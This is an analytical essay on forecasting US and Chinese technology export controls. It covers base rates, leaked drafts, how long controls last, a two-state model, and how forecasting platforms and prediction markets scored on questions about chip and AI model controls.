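Congress complained about remote access for years before BIS acted. The House passed a bill on it in September 2024 and a new version, by 369 votes to 22, on 13 January 2026, according to Gear Live's *The US Is Reportedly Drafting a Rule to Stop China Renting* (2026). The Senate had still not voted by the summer. The Diffusion Rule, issued four months after the 2024 vote, included limited steps on cloud access that never took effect. The remote-access rule came ten months after the 2026 vote.

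Bills are a weak sign mainly because some bill on chip exports is nearly always pending. In November 2026, senators were proposing to review licences for chip sales to China, track exported chips and make allies match American limits, according to the Associated Press. A sign that is always present has a likelihood ratio of 1. A lopsided floor vote is rarer and might have a ratio of perhaps 1.3, though it is better evidence of the direction of policy than of its timing.

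Leaked drafts are much more informative. The table follows eight of the better-known leaks about chip controls since 2022.

| Leak | Subject of the draft | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | AI chips and chipmaking tools | Rule in October 2022 |
| June 2023 | Nvidia's redesigned chips | Rule in October 2023 |
| July 2023 | Chinese customers of American cloud companies | No restriction in force until November 2026 |
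| November 2024 | Chipmaking equipment and memory | Rule in December 2024 |
| December 2024 | Worldwide access to AI chips | Diffusion Rule in January 2025 |
| July 2025 | Chips for Malaysia and Thailand | Rule in November 2026 |
| February 2026 | Permits for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world | Withdrawn in March 2026 |
| August 2026 | Remote access to chips | Rule in November 2026 |

Five of the eight leaked plans led to a matching rule within six months. Against a 10% base rate, that gives a likelihood ratio of 15, which is probably too high because people are more likely to remember leaks that came true than plans that were quietly dropped. A ratio of about 8 allows for that.

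Leaks are usually right about the subject but less reliable about the date. Alper and Freifeld, in *Major cloud providers could get key role in AI chip access*, wrote that the government could release its plan "as soon as this month", and it came out in the middle of the following month. A July 2023 leak, covered in TechRadar's *US looks to cut China cloud access to AWS, Azure and more*, described a requirement for cloud companies to get government approval before serving Chinese customers. BIS took more than three years to restrict remote access, and did so through controls on the chips. The draft on Malaysia and Thailand in TweakTown's *US mulls AI chip restrictions for Malaysia and Thailand* took 16 months to become a rule. A forecaster with a six-month question should count the last two leaks as false alarms.

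Official confirmation does not guarantee that a control will take effect. Commerce sent its draft on worldwide permits to other agencies in late February 2026. It publicly confirmed that it wanted large buyers of AI chips to invest in American AI infrastructure (Tom's Hardware, *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*). On 13 March it withdrew the draft without giving a reason (Reuters, *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips*, 2026). An official then called any discussions of the proposal preliminary (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). A list of finished rules would leave out this case, which resembles the simulated populations that start to fall and then recover.

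### Deadlines, people and scandals

An expiry date shows exactly when a restriction could start, but governments usually postpone it. The licence that softened the Huawei listing had six expiry dates, and BIS extended it at the first five before letting it lapse in August 2020. BIS also extended its stay of the Affiliates Rule in November 2026, a year after the Federal Register had given the original end date. One lapse in seven deadlines, with Jeffreys's half-event added, gives a chance of (1 + 0.5) ÷ (7 + 1), or 19%, that a given deadline passes without an extension. That is a reasonable starting point for the stay's next deadline on 10 January 2027, and it needs no likelihood ratio because it comes directly from the record of past deadlines.

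New leaders are a weak warning sign. In the British data on government priorities, 22% of the largest shifts came in a new government's first year. If about one year in six was a first year, these shifts were only about 1.3 times as common in first years as in the average year.

A change in who controls the drafting probably matters more. On 13 November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that four agencies, including his own, had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List "for months", but that "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). On paper, three of those agencies (Treasury, State and War) could have outvoted Commerce and Energy on the listing committee, but Commerce's control of the process evidently mattered more. Two days later BIS released a remote-access rule that it said Treasury and the National Security Council had written, so outsiders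 who understood the shift had only a weekend to act on it.

Officials' reassurances should lower a forecast only slightly. After the rule came out, Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). If officials give such reassurances 70% as often before tightenings as at other times, the 62% chance of another major expansion within six months falls to 53%. The president's order of 2 June 2026, which kept AI vetting voluntary, came ten days before the order against Anthropic's models.

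Scandals can drive out or embarrass the people who defend a practice, so less pressure is needed for officials to act. The effect seems to depend on whether officials already have a drafted law or rule. After the Luckin Coffee fraud, the Senate took only a month to pass its long-pending bill on foreign auditors. Chinese regulators had published draft amendments to the competition law before Jack Ma's speech. By contrast, the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data led to hearings but no federal privacy law, because Congress had no agreed bill.

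The ratios here are the least certain because the examples come from memory of famous scandals. If a draft restriction already exists when a scandal breaks, a ratio of 2 seems fair for whether a restriction comes within six months, though the effect on whether it comes within two weeks could be much larger. A scandal should hardly move the forecast if there is no draft.

### What outsiders could see before the November 2026 rule

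The forecasts below are a rough reconstruction based on the signs that preceded the remote-access rule. Each is the probability of a restriction within the next six months, calculated from the 10% base rate and the ratios suggested above.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Relation to the drafting | Ratio | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January | House passes the remote-access bill | Before | 1.3 | 13% |
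| 31 May | Guidance on Chinese subsidiaries | Before | 2 | 22% |
| Late August | Leak of a draft on remote access | During | 8 | 70% |
| About 12 November | Nvidia's chief executive resigns | After most of it | 2 | 82% |

In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training a model on Nvidia servers in Thailand. This is the most likely trigger for the drafting of the AI rule. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*, a small group had been working on the rule in the weeks before late August. The table leaves out the accusation because there is no list of similar ones to count.

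The guidance, the House vote and the accusation could therefore have influenced the decision to write a rule. Jensen Huang's resignation and the public quarrel between Bessent and Lutnick could have influenced only the rule's final form and timing. This is somewhat uncertain because nobody outside the government knows how much of the August draft survived after Treasury and the National Security Council took over.

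The 82% is too high if the signs overlap, which they probably do because members of Congress and officials were responding to the same reports of Chinese companies renting chips. Counting only the leak would have given a forecast of 47%.

There were also reasons to expect no tightening. American cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity under contracts of five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which called the arrangements "perfectly legal". Lawyers doubted that BIS could regulate a remote login, and the president was about to meet Xi. Each of these signs warranted a likelihood ratio somewhat below 1. A careful forecaster might have put the probability at 50% or 60% in early November, but by then The Information's report that Commerce was finalising the rule justified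 a much higher figure.

Some of the best evidence was not public. Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its own "no sell" list in June 2025. The Associated Press reported both facts from a government statement issued on the day the rule went on display.

### The Policy Change Index

In *Reading China*, Chan and Zhong (2018) created the Policy Change Index, a possible warning sign for China, from the text of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper. Party leaders control what it prints and use it to prepare the public for new policies, so its priorities may change before policy does.

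Chan and Zhong used about 1.9 million articles from 1946 to early 2019, of which about 12% had appeared on the front page. For each quarter, they trained a neural network on the previous five years to predict from an article's text whether it was on the front page. They then compared the network's accuracy on articles from those five years that they had held back from training with its accuracy on articles from the new quarter. This method requires no judgement about what the articles mean.

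They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of articles the network placed on the front page that were really there) and recall (the share of real front-page articles it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The index is the absolute difference between the two F1 scores. For example, if precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.7 for the five years, F1 is 0.75. If they fall to 0.6 and 0.5 in the new quarter, F1 is 0.55 and the index is 0.20. A large index means the newspaper has started to choose its front page differently.

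Chan and Zhong report that the index jumped months before the Great Leap Forward in 1958, the economic reforms of 1978, the faster reforms of 1993 and the slowdown in reform after 2004. It did not jump before the Cultural Revolution in 1966 or the 2008 stimulus package, and it did not register the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. They explain that Mao planned the Cultural Revolution in secret, the stimulus was a response to a foreign crisis, and the newspaper barely mentioned Tiananmen.

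Sudden crackdowns are often secret or reactive too, which limits the index's usefulness here. Whether the index moved before a policy change also depends on how one dates the change. The index jumped in the first quarter of 1993, before the November date that Chan and Zhong give for the policy but after the party publicly adopted the "socialist market economy" in October 1992. The network also used word meanings learned from the newspaper's text up to 2017, so the tests on earlier decades included some later information.

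Chan and Zhong say the index has given no major false alarms, but they set no threshold for what counts as a jump. The index covers 273 quarters. If it had jumped in just 5% of the quarters that did not precede a major change, it would have given about 13 false alarms and four correct warnings, so only about a quarter of its jumps would have preceded a major change.

The Policy Change Index does not show which direction policy will take, so someone has to read the articles. In early 2019, Chan and Zhong read them as a sign that China would not make major concessions in its trade talks with the United States, and the talks broke down two weeks later (Zhong 2024, *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves*). Changes in Chinese AI policy are usually not restrictions. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) used a classifier to find 1,147 cases under Xi Jinping in which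 one AI directive broadened another and 86 in which it narrowed one. Such changes were six times as common in national documents (9.7% of the pairs compared) as in provincial ones (1.6%), so national texts are the ones to watch.

In *The “Value” of Propaganda* (2020), Chan and Zhong adapted the approach to estimate the probability of political crackdowns. They applied it to the Hong Kong protests in *Predicting Authoritarian Crackdowns* (2021). The method looks for a build-up of hostile coverage like the one before Tiananmen. Because it relies on one main example, it cannot show how often a similar build-up ended without a crackdown.

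### How often governments carry out sanctions threats

An open threat is the plainest warning sign. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset, which Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi updated in 2014, covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005 in which a government threatened sanctions, imposed them, or both. It records who made the threat, what the dispute was about and how it ended. Unlike a list of sanctions in force, it includes threats that never led to sanctions.

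Governments imposed sanctions in about 60% of the cases and only threatened them in the other 40%. The share of threats they carried out must be lower than 60%, because some sanctions came without a threat. If a third of the sanctions did, governments would have carried out a threat in 40% of the cases and not carried one out in another 40%, or half their threats.

TIES leaves out disputes in which nobody made a threat, so forecasters cannot calculate a likelihood ratio from it alone. They also need a base rate from another source. If governments impose sanctions in 5% of ordinary disputes and carry out half their threats, the likelihood ratio for a threat is 19.

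A government may not carry out a serious threat if the target gives way. In 2022, China let American inspectors examine its auditors as a trading ban approached. But for forecasting the ban itself, the threat was a false alarm.

China's threat of countermeasures on 17 November 2026, the day after the remote-access rule went on display, is harder to judge from these data because many TIES cases are trade disputes and the record ends more than a decade before the two countries began to respond to each other's export controls. Since then, China has often followed through quickly, restricting exports of key materials within days of the second and third chip rules. A forecaster in mid-November 2026 therefore had reason to start with a probability above one half that China would carry out its threat.

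## How long sudden controls last

Governments can announce a control, put it into effect and withdraw it within a few weeks, so anyone writing a forecasting question about a new control has to specify which of these events it covers. If BIS publishes a rule in May and suspends it from July through December, the question "Will BIS issue the rule by December?" resolves "yes", but "Will the rule be in force in December?" resolves "no".

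### A rule that took effect but never applied

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had five dates that a question could have referred to:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | The rule takes legal effect |
| 15 January 2025 | Commerce publishes it |
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce announces that it will not enforce it |
| 15 May 2025 | Deadline for companies to start complying with most of it |
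| 19 November 2026 | BIS removes most of it from the regulations |

The Diffusion Rule was legally in effect for 22 months, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped it two days before companies had to comply. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule that removed it, states that it "has never been enforced". A question asking whether the Diffusion Rule would be in effect on 1 January 2026 would therefore have had two defensible answers. Even specialists used the term differently. *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, a May 2025 note from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, gave 15 May as the date when the rule "was to have taken effect", although it was already legally in effect.

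Commerce was unclear about what it had done in May 2025. One version of its press release said that it had "announced" the rescission, and another said that it had "initiated" it. In a 2026 legal decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, GAO concluded that the rule remained in effect and that the refusal to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion.

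The formal repeal could have come sooner. In February 2026 BIS submitted a draft for White House review, then withdrew it on 13 March. BIS had described the project in the government's official agenda as a way to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule and replace it (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). This was the draft on worldwide chip permits, so withdrawing it ended a possible tightening and delayed a loosening by eight months.

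BIS also kept parts of the Diffusion Rule, though not its controls on model weights. Morrison Foerster points out that a licence exception for chip manufacturing survived, as did the worldwide reach of the provision that covers foreign-made chips produced with American technology.

### Three reversals

BIS put ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, on the Entity List in March 2016, but issued a series of temporary licences so that its main companies could keep buying American parts. A year later ZTE admitted 380 violations of export rules and settled with the US government for $1.19 billion. The settlement included a seven-year ban on buying American goods, which BIS suspended on condition that ZTE complied with its terms.

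In March 2018 ZTE told BIS that it had made false statements about disciplining 39 employees involved in the violations. BIS activated the ban on 15 April. ZTE depended on American chips and reportedly had to stop operating, according to Baker McKenzie's *Commerce Department Terminates ZTE Denial Order Issued April 15, 2018*.

The US ban on suppliers selling to ZTE lasted 89 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it on 15 April 2018 and lifted it on 13 July (*Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018*, 2018). President Trump had tweeted on 13 May that he and Xi Jinping were "working together" on the problem (Benton Institute, *Commerce Dept Lifts Ban on US Suppliers Selling to Chinese Firm ZTE*), and on 8 June ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion and place $400 million in escrow. Members of both parties in Congress backed a bill to restore the ban (Wiley, *Commerce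 Lifts Ban on ZTE*, 2018), but the bill failed. ZTE still faces a suspended ten-year ban, which BIS can activate until 2028 if the company breaks the terms.

**Nvidia's H20 chip.** In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with the 2023 rule, and it took a $4.5 billion charge on stock and orders it could no longer use. In July officials promised to grant licences, and linked the decision to talks in which China had agreed to resume exports of rare-earth magnets. The first licences came in August. The licence requirement stayed in place, so a forecasting question about whether the H20 needed a licence would have resolved "yes" throughout.

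In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its controls further. It replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to the level of the H200, which has almost seven times the processing power of the H20. Total shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export. The bureau kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations in other countries.

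In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China was by then restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Most of each buyer's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

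Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them and gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. A forecaster who correctly predicted that Washington would loosen this control could still have badly misjudged sales.

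On 29 September 2025, BIS released the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies. It took effect the same day, though a temporary general licence exempted many dealings in allied countries. On 30 October, after trade negotiations with China, the United States announced a one-year pause, which began on 10 November, six weeks after the rule took effect. Egan, Fisch and colleagues note in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that the pause covers the whole rule, including its application to subsidiaries of listed companies that have nothing to do with China.

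BIS estimated in the Federal Register (2025) that suspending the rule for a year would spare companies 245 licence applications, surprisingly few for a rule that reached thousands of businesses. Many suppliers would probably have stopped selling to an affected customer instead of applying. In November 2026 BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

### China's matching suspensions

China introduced licensing for some rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, in April 2025 and greatly widened it in October, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The October package also covered industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). Several of these measures were due to start on 8 November 2025, but China suspended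 them the day before as its part of the deal over the Affiliates Rule.

Both governments extended their one-year pauses by two months. China announced its extension on 9 November 2026, with the same end date as the American one. Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, described the two decisions as formalising an extension of the trade truce before an expected meeting between Trump and Xi. China also extended its suspension of the export bans it had imposed on 16 American organisations in April 2025, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

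A week after threatening countermeasures over the American remote-access rule, China again extended the suspension of its 2024 ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, this time to 27 January 2027. The extension shows how well the arrangement was holding, but some controls remained. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the part of the 2024 notice barring exports to American military users stayed in force. The rare-earth licensing of April 2025 also continued.

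If the American stay lapses, China will very probably let its own suspensions lapse too, and the reverse is also likely, so forecasters should not treat the January deadlines as independent. If each had an independent 19% chance of lapsing, both would lapse less than 4% of the time. If China follows an American lapse nine times in ten, both would lapse about 17% of the time.

### Bargaining chips or a ratchet

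One explanation is that governments impose controls partly to have something to give up in negotiations, so a control ends when the other side offers enough. The Affiliates Rule and the H20 requirement fit this explanation well. The action against ZTE does too, although BIS had a legal case against the company that was unrelated to trade policy.

According to the other account, controls accumulate and do not loosen. Officials have a reason to defend an existing control and to close the gaps that companies find, while anyone who proposes removing it risks looking weak on China. The Huawei listing has lasted since 2019, and BIS has repeatedly widened the October 2022 chip rule.

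The two accounts disagree about what happens to an established control when a deal is on offer, and the Busan truce of October 2025 is the best test so far. The United States gave up its newest control, which was a month old, and left the core chip rules in place. Three months later it eased those rules for the H200 by changing how officials review applications, but it kept the licence requirement. On this evidence, governments will trade away recent controls but mostly not older ones, though they may agree to loosen them.

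Reversals also tend to leave some controls in place. ZTE was left with a suspended ban, parts of the Diffusion Rule survive, and Anthropic accepted closer vetting when Commerce lifted the 18-day controls on its models. A government can therefore lift a prominent restriction and still have more control than it had before imposing it.

### Which controls survive

The table lists ten large American controls. It leaves out the remote-access rule of November 2026, which is too new, and counts the Huawei measures of 2019 and 2020 as one.

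| Control | How long before the government gave way | Part of trade talks? | Aimed at one or a few companies? | Did allies adopt similar controls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models, 2026 | 18 days | No | Yes | No |
| Chip-design software, 2025 | About 5 weeks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Affiliates Rule, 2025 | 6 weeks | Yes | No | No |
| ZTE, 2018 | 13 weeks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Diffusion Rule, 2025 | 17 weeks | No | No | No, some protested |
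| H20, 2025 | About 17 weeks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Huawei, 2019 | In force after 7.6 years | Yes | Yes | Some |
| First chip rule, 2022 | In force after 4.2 years | No | No | On equipment |
| Second chip rule, 2023 | In force after 3.1 years | No | No | On equipment |
| Third chip rule, 2024 | In force after 2 years | No | No | On equipment |

Governments reversed four of the five controls that figured in trade talks, and two of the other five. They also reversed four of the five controls aimed at one or a few companies, and two of the five with a broader scope. Controls that figured in trade talks or targeted a few companies therefore seem to be shorter-lived, but ten cases are too few to establish by how much. Hindsight may also have affected which controls were coded as part of trade talks, because people are more likely to describe a control as a bargaining chip after a government has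 traded it away. The Huawei listing is the exception in both groups. Trump offered to relax it during trade talks in 2019, but it outlasted the talks.

Allied support perfectly separates the controls that lasted from those that did not, but forecasters should treat this pattern with caution. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their equipment controls months after the American rule of October 2022, and no ally could have matched an order that lasted 18 days. Controls that last may therefore gain support because allies have time to act, as much as support helps them last. Allied opposition is better evidence because it comes early, and it probably helped to end the Diffusion Rule.

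The cost to American firms is a poor guide to how long a control lasts, because all ten controls were expensive for somebody. Whether officials can reduce that cost without lifting the control seems to matter more. Temporary licences helped keep the Huawei listing in place through its first year, and Nvidia could still sell redesigned chips after 2022. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models gave ordinary customers no such relief.

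A control is more likely to end if its target can do what the government wants. ZTE paid a fine, Anthropic added a safeguard, and China avoided delistings in 2022 by letting inspectors in. The chip rules are meant to keep China from getting advanced computing power, so China has no comparable payment or fix to offer.

### A model with two states

The base-rate and hazard models estimate when tolerance will end. To estimate whether a restriction will be in force on a given day, a forecaster also needs the rate at which restrictions end. In a two-state model, a practice is either free or restricted. Governments restrict free practices at rate a per year and lift restrictions at rate b per year.

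Let R be the long-run share of time under restriction. Over a long period, moves into restriction must balance moves out of it, so a × (1 − R) = b × R, which gives:

R = a ÷ (a + b)

If a is 0.25, a practice is tightened once every four years of freedom on average. If restrictions last 18 days on average, as the June 2026 controls did, b is about 20 a year and R is 0.25 ÷ 20.25, or 1%. The four lasting controls in the table have been in force for a total of 16.9 years with no repeal. Adding Jeffreys's half-event gives a b of 0.03 and an R of 0.25 ÷ 0.28, or 89%. The same rate of tightening can therefore leave a practice restricted 1% or 89% of the time, depending on how long controls last.

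These are long-run figures. If the practice is free today, the chance that it is under restriction after t years is:

R × (1 − e^(−(a+b)t))

If b, the annual rate at which restrictions are lifted, is 0.03, the chance that a restriction is in force is 22% after one year and takes about two and a half years to get halfway to its long-run level of 89%. If b is 20, that chance levels off at about 1% within a few months. The chance that the government imposes a restriction at some point during the year is still 22%, so the probability for "at any time" is about twenty times the probability for "on 31 December".

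The ten cases suggest that b falls as a control ages, although the model assumes it is constant. All six reversals came within about four months. During those months the controls were in force for a combined total of roughly 2.5 years, so the loosening rate was about 2.4 a year. After four months it was close to zero. This is the split-population pattern again, with some controls fragile from the start and others durable. A forecaster can use a high b for a new control and cut it sharply once the control has survived for half a year. There are too few cases to set an exact cut-off, and a stronger trade deal could still end an old control.

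### From an announcement to the end date

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that BIS will announce a broad new chip rule within six months and, if it does, a one-in-three chance that it will suspend the rule before the six months are over. The chance that the rule will be in force at the end of the six months is then 0.40 × 2/3, or about 27%.

The one-in-three chance of failure is a judgement, but the table gives it some support. BIS backed down on two of the five broad rules within about four months. A rule announced late in the period would have less time to fail, which lowers that 40% rate to about a third. Four of the five orders against single companies failed, so two in three might be a fairer estimate for that kind of order, and the forecast would drop to 13%.

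The forecaster should estimate the chance that BIS suspends a rule given that it has announced the rule. A trade truce makes new rules less likely, so a rule announced during one may be a sign that the truce is already failing, and then BIS would have less reason to suspend it.

Suspensions can end too. If the stay in this example were due to expire before the end date, earlier deadlines suggest a 19% chance that it would lapse. The rule would then return in 0.40 × 1/3 × 0.19, or 2.5%, of cases, raising the forecast from 27% to 29%.

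## How forecasters have done on technology controls

Since 2023, several forecasting platforms and prediction markets have run questions on US technology controls. Crowds overestimated the chance of broad new controls in 2025, and traders underestimated the chance that the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models would end quickly.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives a new chip rule a 30% chance and BIS issues it, the score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If BIS doesn't issue it, the score is 0.09. Lower is better, and anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some platforms add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.

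When events are rare, these scores are misleading for a long time. Suppose three people answer ten similar questions, and the government tightens controls only in the tenth case.

| Forecaster | Total after nine quiet questions | Score on the tightening | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| Always says 10% | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.090 |
| Says 20% nine times, then 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.052 |

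If controls tighten only on the last of ten questions, the forecaster who always says "no change" has a perfect record after nine, and the one with the best judgement ranks last. Even after the tightening, forecasting 0% every time gives an average Brier score only 0.01 worse than forecasting 10% every time, because the penalty for a single miss is capped at 1.

The skill score is more informative because it compares each forecaster with the base rate. It is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's average Brier score to the average from always forecasting the base rate, here 0.090. The forecaster who saw the tightening coming has a skill score of 42%, and the one who always says 0% has −11%. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and it has no upper limit. A forecaster who said 1% before the tightening would score 4.6, one who said 10%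 would score 2.3, and one who said 0% would get an infinitely bad score.

### RAND's two questions

The research organisation RAND runs a public platform that combines volunteers' probabilities into a consensus forecast. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* covered controls on advanced AI chips, cloud access to AI computing and AI model weights. A measure counted only if it took effect between 1 May and 31 December 2025 and applied broadly, not just to a single country or entity.

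According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the consensus forecast was about 55% on 9 May and about 56% on 31 July. It fell to 10% by early December and ended at 5%. The question resolved "no".

Most of the drop probably came from having less time left in the year, rather than from forecasters learning from events. If the chance of a new control had been the same every day, a forecast of 56% with five months left would have fallen to 13% with 26 days left, close to the actual 10%. By the same reasoning, the forecast should have fallen from 55% in early May to about 40% by the end of July, but it didn't. Commerce had said in May that it would replace the AI Diffusion Rule, which may have kept forecasters expecting a broad new rule, but no replacement came that year.

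Commerce tightened controls while the question was open, restricting sales of chip-design software to China in May and issuing the Affiliates Rule in September. But the software restrictions applied only to China, and the Affiliates Rule was based on who owned the buyer, not on chips or models specifically. A forecaster who correctly expected the administration to keep tightening controls therefore still lost points.

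On 4 November 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened a narrower question, *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025), about controls explicitly targeting frontier AI development by 31 July 2026. To count, a measure had to name AI models, their weights or their training in its text, and again could not be limited to one country or entity. RAND had also learned from the Diffusion Rule, and this time counted a rule if its effective date fell in the window, even if enforcement came later.

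The RAND Forecasting Initiative's consensus forecast was 14% in mid-December 2025. Under RAND's wording, the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models should not count because it applied to only one company, and neither should anything else the government did before the end of July. On that reading, the forecast has an excellent Brier score of 0.02. If the question is instead read as "will the US restrict frontier AI?", the same forecast scores 0.74.

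### Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus also combines volunteers' forecasts. In December 2024, 73 forecasters answering its question *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software* gave a 75% chance that this would happen by the end of 2025. A few weeks later, the US issued the Diffusion Rule, which included controls on model weights.

It became unclear whether that settled the question when Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. On Manifold, where traders bet play money, a copy of the question titled *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software* stood at 80% in July 2025. By mid-December it had fallen to 4%, so traders had evidently decided that an unenforced rule would not count. The forecasters of December 2024 had correctly expected such a rule, but they could not have known that Commerce would not enforce it, or how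 much that would affect their score.

The question most similar to the June order was Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023), about the interfaces that customers' software uses to access AI models. Its deadline was also the end of 2025. In October 2025, the 93 forecasters put the chance at 1.9%. The US imposed no restriction by the deadline, but it imposed one five and a half months later.

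The crowd's 1.9% forecast was a little low but defensible, because it covered only the two or three months that were left, for which the base-rate formula gives 3% to 4%. "No change" was also the right forecast on the Metaculus question of whether the US would cap the computing power available to AI projects before 2026, which resolved "no".

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just called for a pause in large AI training runs, brought together about 20 AI specialists, policy experts and professional forecasters for two days. They wrote four scenarios for 2030 and estimated how various US policies would affect them. Only five or six people answered a typical question, and Metaculus warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience".

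In the group's story for one scenario, a terrorist cell uses a language model in 2026 to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the outcry leads governments towards a pause. The group imagined drastic action following a public disaster, whereas the US government acted in June 2026 over a reported weakness in a product's safeguards, with no known victim.

### Betting on the end of the June order

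Almost as soon as the June order arrived, Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet with cryptocurrency, opened a contract on whether the government would lift the foreign-user ban on Fable 5 by 30 June. On 14 June only 14 people had traded it, for a total of $334, according to the data site Struct (2026). Two days later the price was 49%, and 93 people had traded $12,650, according to CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026).

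Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, ran contracts on when Anthropic would restore access. Around 17 June, it reported prices of 57% for a return before 1 July, 67% before 10 July and 75% before 17 July.

Prices then swung widely. FutureSearch's *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026) tracks Polymarket's price for restored access by about the end of the month. The price peaked at 73% on 18 June and fell to 34% by 23 June, even though President Trump said between those dates that Anthropic was no longer a national-security threat. It jumped to 51% on 25 June but was back near 30% that evening, about the same as Kalshi's price.

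Some of those moves may reflect trades by a handful of people. On 24 June, Polymarket's contract on US access by 30 June was at 41%, and traders had exchanged about $40 in the previous day, according to Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30* (2026). The site warned that small orders could move the price.

Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, the last day of Polymarket's window, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July, one day too late for Kalshi's earliest date. A related Polymarket contract, on access by 3 July, stood at about 24% on the morning Commerce acted and at 99% a day later, according to Orrery (2026). Traders reacted quickly once the news was public, but the earlier price had given almost no warning of it.

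### Explanations for the errors

Status-quo bias is the tendency to give too much probability to things staying as they are. There is little evidence in the record that this bias is why abrupt changes surprise people, though it is the natural explanation.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad new US controls, May to December 2025 | 56% (31 July) | No | 0.31 | Expected too much change |
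| Limits on foreign access to AI interfaces before 2026 | 1.9% (October) | No | 0.00 | None |
| Limits on computing power before 2026 | 1.5% (December) | No | 0.00 | None |
| Order lifted by 30 June 2026 | 49% (16 June) | Yes | 0.26 | Expected too little change |
| Access restored before 1 July 2026 | 57% (17 June) | No, by one day | 0.32 | Expected too much change |
| US access restored by 3 July 2026 | 24% (30 June) | Yes | 0.58 | Expected too little change |

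Two forecasts overestimated the chance of change, two underestimated it, and the two confident forecasts of "no change" were right. Forecasters may overestimate the chance of further change after a shock. In mid-June, traders in Manifold's *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives* (2026) put a 52% chance on a binding new order against another American model by the end of the year. The base-rate formula, with one event in three and a half years, gives 19%. The year is not over, and the outcome may depend on whether the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer came from a binding order.

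Question wording did more damage, and not only when it was vague. The title of Metaculus's question about generative AI software did not make clear whether an unenforced rule counted. Polymarket's short description referred to the government rescinding the ban, while the full rules also accepted some waivers and modifications. CryptoSlate's analysis treated the doubt over partial relief as a reason to favour "no". RAND's questions were precise but excluded measures aimed at one country or one company, which are much of how the US now tightens controls. At least three of the eight major expansions since October 2022 were of this kind (the H20 requirement, the design-software letters and the order on Anthropic's models).

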